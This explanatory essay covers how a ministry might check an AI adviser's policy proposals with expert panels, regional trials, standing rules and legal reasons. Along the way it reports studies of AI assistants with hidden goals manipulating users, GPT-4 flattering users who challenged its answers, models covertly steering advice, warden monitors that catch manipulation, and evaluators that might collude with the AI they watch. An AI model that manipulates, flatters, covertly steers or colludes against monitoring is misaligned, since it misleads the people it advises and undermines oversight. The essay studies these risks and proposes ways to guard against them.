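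Experience only partly protects people from trusting wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The suggestions were probably wrong more often than a real product's would be. Still, a short run of correct suggestions was enough to make specialists trust wrong ones, which should worry a ministry that judges its AI adviser by its record.

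Researchers call this excessive reliance *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to it than a similar sample of the public. Training may partly explain this, but 20 hours of training did not protect the doctors.

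Questioning the adviser may not help either. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When they challenged its answers, it often produced more statistics supporting the same conclusion, then apologized and flattered them if they persisted. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may behave differently, but panel members would be wise to check claims in the original sources rather than ask the adviser whether it is sure.

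AI panel members can be swayed by a speaker's credentials. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave way to an opinion 3.5 per cent of the time when it came from a medical student and 14.4 per cent of the time when it came from a specialist. The organisers should remove names and titles from the arguments they show to AI members, even though a real specialist is more likely to be right.

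### A second AI that gives warnings

The ministry could have another AI system read members' conversations with the adviser and warn them about manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 120 people recruited online. Each person discussed four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, whether to share computer files, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

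Without warnings, people did what the manipulative assistant was steering them to do 65.4 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 30.4 per cent when a second, weaker model, called a warden, privately warned them.

But the warden also led people to reject good advice. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If rejecting good advice does as much harm as following bad advice, a warden prevents more harm than it causes only when more than about one assistant in five is manipulative. If one in ten is manipulative, the warden prevents 3.5 bad decisions in every 100 decisions and causes 7.7.

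The warden did worst on hiring, which is probably the decision most like choosing between policies. It reduced the manipulator's success by only 19 points, a statistically insignificant drop, and often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. A warden on the ministry's panel might object whenever the adviser explained that fewer deaths would mean longer waits.

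Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models played the people. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. Even wardens no more capable than the models they protected cut it to 13.5 per cent, which is encouraging for a ministry whose adviser is more capable than any available warden. However, honest assistants' success rate also fell by 14.8 percentage points. In all these tests, the manipulation took place within a short conversation. A warden might find nothing to report if the adviser politely presented a policy model that assumed far too many doctors would follow the rules.

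Warnings about specific answers may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's diagnoses, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial could not separate the effects of the two additions. The other models were also rating medical cases with known answers, and they would be much less reliable on the antibiotic rules, especially if they shared the adviser's mistakes.

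### An adviser that chooses the options

The adviser can get its way without changing anyone's forecast, because it wrote the proposal that the panel is judging. Suppose its strict rules would avert 2,400 deaths a year, and a milder version would avert 2,200 while causing half as many extra cases of sepsis. If the adviser leaves out the milder version, the panel can forecast the effects of the strict rules perfectly and the ministry may still choose the worse policy. Scoring the panel's forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be correct.

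The order of the options can matter as well. Imagine that three ministers must choose between strict rules, mild rules and the present ones:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Strict | Mild | Present |
| Finance | Mild | Present | Strict |
| Agriculture | Present | Strict | Mild |

If the ministers first vote between the mild policy and the present one, mild wins and then loses to strict. If they first vote between strict and mild, strict wins and then loses to present. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the policy, as long as the ministers vote for the one they prefer at each stage.

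In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) argued that the way a group sorts its options strongly influences what it chooses. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) examines a flying club's vote on which aircraft to keep. It concludes that a person can sometimes control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances this covered.

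An adviser can also choose which true facts to stress. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made language models take sides on questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. In fresh sessions, the models covertly steered their advice towards the side they had taken, and models from different companies did so to different degrees. An adviser that favoured strict rules might make only accurate statements but discuss hospitals at length and farms in one sentence.

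#### Rival proposals

The ministry can weaken the adviser's control by asking for proposals from competing AI systems. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this can work even if no system's goals exactly match the user's. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each built by a different drug company. Each system aims for good treatment but is biased towards its own company's drug. In an average of the systems' goals, these biases cancel and only the doctor's aim remains.

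More generally, let *u* be how much the user values an outcome and *U<sub>i</sub>* how much adviser *i* values it. The proof requires that some weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, none of them negative, and a constant *c* make

$$u\approx w_1U_1+w_2U_2+\cdots+w_kU_k+c.$$

If the user is about to make a bad choice, a better one would raise *u*, so it must also raise *U<sub>i</sub>* for at least one adviser. That adviser has a reason to tell her about it. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium she does as well as she would with a perfectly loyal adviser, provided that such an adviser could have led her to the best choice.

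One of the ministry's advisers might come from a company that sells rapid tests and another from a company that sells antibiotics. The second would gain by exposing unnecessary tests. But if every developer profits when hospitals rely more on AI, all the advisers will share that bias, and averaging their advice will not remove it. The proof also assumes that the user knows how each system will behave and can learn the best choice from an honest one. A ministry that cannot follow the reasoning may fail to learn the best choice even when an adviser is trying to help.

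Rival systems should therefore write their proposals from the ministry's own statement of its goals, before they see the first proposal. Otherwise they may produce small variations on it. At least one rival proposal should come from people, because AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The panel can then answer the same target questions about each proposal. This takes the panel more time, but a milder version of the first proposal won't be considered unless someone submits it.

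The evidence for these defences varies a good deal.

| Step | Weakness | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding members | Prizes for the top few encourage extreme forecasts and secrecy | Lottery prizes, more questions, rewards for the whole panel | Sempere and Lawsen simulated the distortion; the remedies are proposals |
| Weighting members | A member answers seeds honestly and misstates the target | Declare interests; recalculate without each member | Arithmetic shows who can swing the result, not who is lying |
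| Reciprocal scoring | Friends on different teams share answers | Anonymity, monitoring, more than two teams | Karger and colleagues recommend these, without a test against cheats |
| Setting up and pooling | Organisers choose seeds, members or cut-offs after seeing their effect | Advance registration, outside seed-setters, several weightings | Karger and colleagues' experiment shows how registration works, not whether it improves panels |
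| Presenting the case | The adviser persuades with a flood of claims | Limits on length; a written case | AI lost its advantage over debaters at human length and speed, but the listeners were not experts |
| Talking to the adviser | The adviser steers members towards a hidden goal | A second AI that warns them | Success fell from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent, with some loss of good advice |
| Choosing the options | The adviser omits a better policy | Independent rival proposals | Collina and colleagues offer a proof that holds if the advisers' biases offset one another |

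## From the panel's estimate to a decision

Suppose nobody has manipulated the procedure, and the minister accepts the panel's performance-weighted estimate of a 35 per cent chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths a year. She still has to decide what to do, and the right decision also depends on what there is to gain and lose. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, but would plant a tree with a 35 per cent chance of surviving.

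The minister has been using a threshold of 50 per cent, which makes sense only under particular assumptions. Since the ministry requires the rules to avert more than 1,000 deaths a year, it can treat their burdens as equal to 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose for simplicity that the rules either work and avert 2,000 deaths a year, or fail and avert none. They then produce a net gain equivalent to 1,000 lives a year if they work and an equal net loss if they fail.

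If the gain is *G*, the loss is *L* and the chance of success is *p*, adopting the rules beats rejecting them when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With equal gains and losses, the threshold is 50 per cent. But if the rules would avert 3,000 deaths when they work, as the adviser predicts, the gain doubles and the threshold drops to 33 per cent. The panel's 35 per cent would then be just enough to justify adoption. So ministers should choose these figures themselves, before they see the panel's estimate. If the adviser chose them, it could decide the outcome without changing any forecast.

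### Adopt, reject or try the rules in one region

The minister can also run a trial. Suppose she is planning for ten years, and rules adopted nationally now would stay in place for all ten because hospitals would rebuild their laboratories around them. She could instead try the rules for two years in a region with a tenth of the population, then adopt them nationally for the other eight if the results are good. Assume the trial's result is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the rules work.

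The table shows the average result of each option in lives, after subtracting the burdens.

| Option | If the rules work (35%) | If they fail (65%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | +10,000 | −10,000 | −3,000 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial first | +6,600 | −1,800 | +1,140 |

If the rules work, the trial saves 200 lives and has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another 8,000 saved. If they fail, it loses 200 lives and has a 20 per cent chance of leading to the loss of another 8,000. The trial is the best option even though the rules will probably fail, because the ministry can stop before most of the potential loss occurs.

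With these payoffs, the trial is best whenever the panel's estimate is between about 21 and 71 per cent. That range includes the equal-weight estimate of 56 per cent, so the minister can start a trial without settling how much influence B deserves.

But if the rules work, waiting for a trial means losing 1,800 of the 10,000 lives that immediate adoption would have saved, even if the trial's result is correct. In a fast-moving epidemic, most of the benefit might be gone before the trial ends.

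A trial is also useless if no result would change the decision. Suppose this one is right only 60 per cent of the time. A good result would then raise the chance that the rules work from 35 to 45 per cent, which is still below the minister's threshold. She would reject the rules whatever the result, so the trial would lead to 60 deaths on average with no benefit. To be worth running, it has to be right at least about 66 per cent of the time.

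A real trial might not show whether the rules work. Two years is long enough to see whether doctors prescribe less, but perhaps not whether fewer patients die. A region that volunteers may also have unusually keen doctors. The panel should forecast the trial's results both if the rules work and if they don't. If the two forecasts are nearly the same, the ministry needs a longer trial or a different one.

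The calculation also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rules lead doctors to prescribe a last-line drug so often that bacteria everywhere become resistant to it, causing 250,000 extra deaths over fifty years. That possibility alone adds 2,500 expected deaths, but the panel's answer could still be 35 per cent, because the panel was asked only whether the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths a year. The organisers need to ask a separate question about the worst outcomes.

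### Rules to set in advance

The ministry will face choices like this with every AI proposal. A minister who decides case by case can always find a reason to do what she already wanted, so the ministry could adopt standing rules instead.

The ministry could demand a higher probability of success for decisions it can't undo. In the example, permanent adoption beats rejection only if that probability exceeds 50 per cent. If the ministry could repeal the rules after two years, and had learned as much by then as it would from the trial, the threshold would be only 30 per cent. Officials should classify a proposal as reversible or irreversible before they see the panel's estimate. They should ask what repeal would involve in practice, because even a law that parliament can repeal quickly may already have closed every laboratory that used the old methods.

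The ministry could also require staged adoption, with stopping conditions fixed in advance. It might start in a few districts, expand only if prescriptions fall by a fifth, and stop if sepsis admissions rise too far above those in districts that kept the present rules. If it chooses the first districts at random, it gets a fair comparison and can score forecasts for both options without leaving national policy to chance.

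When officials check a stopping condition repeatedly, they may stop a harmless policy by chance. Suppose they check sepsis admissions every month for two years, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the months are unrelated, a harmless policy has a 71 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm and being stopped. To keep that overall risk at 5 per cent, officials need a stricter test, with only about a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check. But a stricter test takes longer to detect real harm, so the ministry has to decide how many extra sepsis cases it will tolerate while it waits for stronger evidence.

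A veto protects against dangers that are hidden in the panel's average. For example, the chief medical officer might be allowed to block a proposal if she can name a serious harm that nobody has ruled out. But each additional veto also blocks some good policies. If five officials hold vetoes and each independently blocks a tenth of the good proposals, only 59 per cent of them survive. Vetoes also favour the present rules, under which 10,000 people die each year. The ministry could make a veto lapse after a few months unless its holder publishes evidence for it.

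Finally, the rules could expire after five years unless parliament renews them. An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the policy and gives officials a reason to collect the data they will need. But renewal can become a formality, especially if the adviser that wrote the rules also writes the report on how well they worked.

### Proposals that cannot start small

Some policies work only at full scale. A country can't test driving on the other side of the road in one district. A regional trial of the antibiotic rules has a milder form of this problem, because bacteria cross regional borders. If half the resistant infections among patients in the trial region come from outside it, rules that would cut deaths by a fifth nationally might cut them there by only a tenth. Hospitals may also refuse to build new laboratories for a scheme that could end in two years, in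 which case good rules would do badly in the trial.

Other proposals can't be undone even if they start small. A ministry can't recall a genetically altered insect that spreads by itself, or instructions it has published for making a dangerous virus. Staging also gives little protection against harm that appears only after the last checkpoint, such as resistance that takes fifteen years to develop.

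An AI adviser could avoid being tested by proposing a policy that supposedly works only at full scale, so the ministry should check that claim too. It can ask a rival AI system to design a version that can start small, and ask the panel how much of the benefit that version would lose. If no such version exists, the ministry has to decide using the evidence available beforehand, and it should apply its higher threshold for irreversible acts.

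### Forecasts that trigger regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes a system in which forecasts lead to action automatically. He wants regulators to act before an AI company's models have demonstrated a dangerous ability. Many existing plans wait until tests reveal one, which may be too late.

Under his proposal, a government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasters, called evaluators, on different companies' models. They would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would separately forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company continued as planned. If the chance rose above a set level, regulators would pause that company's development of more advanced models and people would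 carry out a thorough audit. Work could resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck specifies each forecast as precisely as a betting contract. His example fixes five things:

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
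| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Cause | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially |

Nobody can test a forecaster on a series of such disasters, so the evaluators would also answer seed questions about more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. Abaluck also suggests forecasting how much new models could speed up the training of other models, an early sign of AI that improves itself. Before relying on the evaluators, regulators would compare them with human forecasters. In June, Abaluck found that the best models were about level with the public's median forecast but still behind superforecasters, although the Forecasting Research Institute reported the next month that they had probably caught up.

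The seed questions are a weak point because an evaluator could predict release dates well for years and still misjudge the chance of a million deaths by a factor of ten. If its warning led to a pause, nobody would find out whether the warning had been right.

Abaluck acknowledges several other difficulties. An evaluator might collude with the AI it is watching, so he would use models from different sources and hide from the companies which ones were in use. Companies might conceal information, so he proposes penalties up to criminal charges. He doubts that regulators could entirely prevent an AI model from hiding code. He does not specify how much risk should trigger a pause, except to say that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly be too much.

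Regulators would also need a rule for combining risks. Abaluck mentions using the largest one, but that could understate the danger. If a company's work creates ten independent risks of 5 per cent each, the largest is 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent.

He also notes that a high forecast shows that some action is needed, but not which one. A pause might not reduce the danger if it came from a model already in use. This is less of a problem in the ministry's trial, because officials know what they would be stopping. They could suspend the rules if the panel's forecast of extra sepsis cases passed a fixed level, and resume them once the forecast of extra cases under resumed rules had stayed below that level for three months.

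### The duty to give reasons

Even if the numbers support adoption, the ministry may have to justify its decision in court. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed rules, consider public comments and state the basis and purpose of the final version. If an agency ignores an important comment, a court may strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious".

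*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that courts ask whether an agency dealt with the relevant evidence and explained its choices. They judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. Judges seldom know enough science to say whether the agency was right. The courts' requirements let people challenge decisions that affect them, but they take agencies a lot of time and work to meet. In Caputo's example, changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

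American agencies began using AI in this process before anyone had settled how it fits these requirements. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) lists several plans. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, and the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

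The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI for a more modest task, judging whether a public comment supports or opposes a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report. Former federal officials warn in the report that courts may overturn rules made with AI. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and people generally can't trace how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. The officials' warning is about future cases, and sorting comments is much easier to defend than letting a model choose the policy.

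A challenger also has to know that an agency used AI. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies don't disclose its use in specific rules and that readers may not recognise AI-written text. In her abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she accepts that AI can legitimately help but insists that "policy decisions are human terrain". The council in Kingsland likewise voted without knowing that a chatbot had drafted its ordinances.

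*Some First Principles* argues that agencies should not use AI output if checking it would take as much work as doing the analysis themselves. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but can't easily check whether it is consistent with all of them. In the antibiotic case, the ministry can't check the adviser's model at all, so under this principle it could not rely on the model. It could still use the panel's estimate if the panel's members based it on evidence they understood, such as past reforms and the regional trial.

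### Whether "80 per cent" is a reason

Suppose the trial goes well, the panel raises its estimate to 80 per cent and the minister adopts the rules. If a patients' group sues and asks why she adopted them, could she answer that a well-calibrated panel gave the rules an 80 per cent chance of averting more than 1,000 deaths a year?

This answer alone would probably fail in an American court. If the group had objected that rural patients would wait four days for a test, the figure of 80 per cent would neither address that objection nor explain why the lives saved justify the delays. Caputo argues that such choices need democratic approval and warns of "values laundering", in which officials hide a political choice behind an apparently neutral AI system.

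But the estimate could support one part of the answer. Caputo proposes a standard called *deference to audit* for agencies that use AI. Judges can see whether an agency tested a pollution model, monitored its performance and had outsiders verify the results, even if they can't tell whether the model has the right settings. If the agency had done these things, judges would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. The agency would have to publish a dossier on each AI system, including its purpose, test results, known weaknesses and who is responsible for it.

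Caputo's proposed change in the law concerns AI systems, but a panel of experts could meet a similar standard fairly easily. The ministry could publish its registered plan, the seed questions, each member's scores, the results under other weightings and the members' reasons. A judge who couldn't follow the science could still ask whether the seed questions resembled the target question. If they did not, the 80 per cent would deserve less weight.

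The minister also has reason to admit that the estimate mattered. Caputo warns that if courts demand an ordinary explanation for an AI system's output, agencies will invent one afterwards. If the minister relied on the panel because nobody could follow the adviser's model, a confident account of how resistance will fall would be misleading. She should say that she relied on the panel's estimate of the effect, show why the panel's record is relevant, answer the main objections and defend the trade-off as her own.

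### More scrutiny or better excuses

Caputo is optimistic about what AI could do for government beyond the courtroom. He thinks governments have long needed expert agencies to handle difficult problems, but nobody outside those agencies can understand them well enough to oversee them. AI could make the agencies easier to understand. A chatbot could explain a proposed rule to a patient and point to the evidence behind each claim, and a legislator's staff could ask it which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the estimate would change under different ones.

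The economist James Broughel expects much less. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel argues that AI would make agencies more capable without changing what their officials want. An agency that had already made a decision could use AI to write a more impressive justification for it. Making the agency's reasoning easier to read would not help if the published reasons were not the real ones.

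Broughel adds that AI may reduce the value of public comments. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so it showed that its author had something at stake and something worth saying. AI lets anyone write one with little of either. Even before modern chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to write.

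In a short reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo concedes that agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could change officials' incentives by letting legislators, courts and the public examine decisions directly. An agency is less likely to hide a weak assumption if its critics can find it quickly. In his longer article, he recognises that an agency could bias the chatbot that explains its rules. He proposes a legal requirement to present credible alternatives, with outsiders checking the chatbot's answers.

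The antibiotic proposal partly supports each of them. An AI critic could help a patients' group discover the adviser's mistake about the pilot, as Caputo hopes. But if the minister promised the rules before the election, she could correct the mistake, have the adviser rewrite the justification and still adopt the rules. Greater openness would change her decision only if someone could penalize her for ignoring the correction.

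The standing rules would help with this, because a minister who has published her threshold and stopping conditions can't quietly adjust them to suit the result. The ministry could also publish how often a low estimate or a failed trial led it to drop a proposal the minister wanted. If that never happened in 40 proposals, Broughel's description would probably fit.
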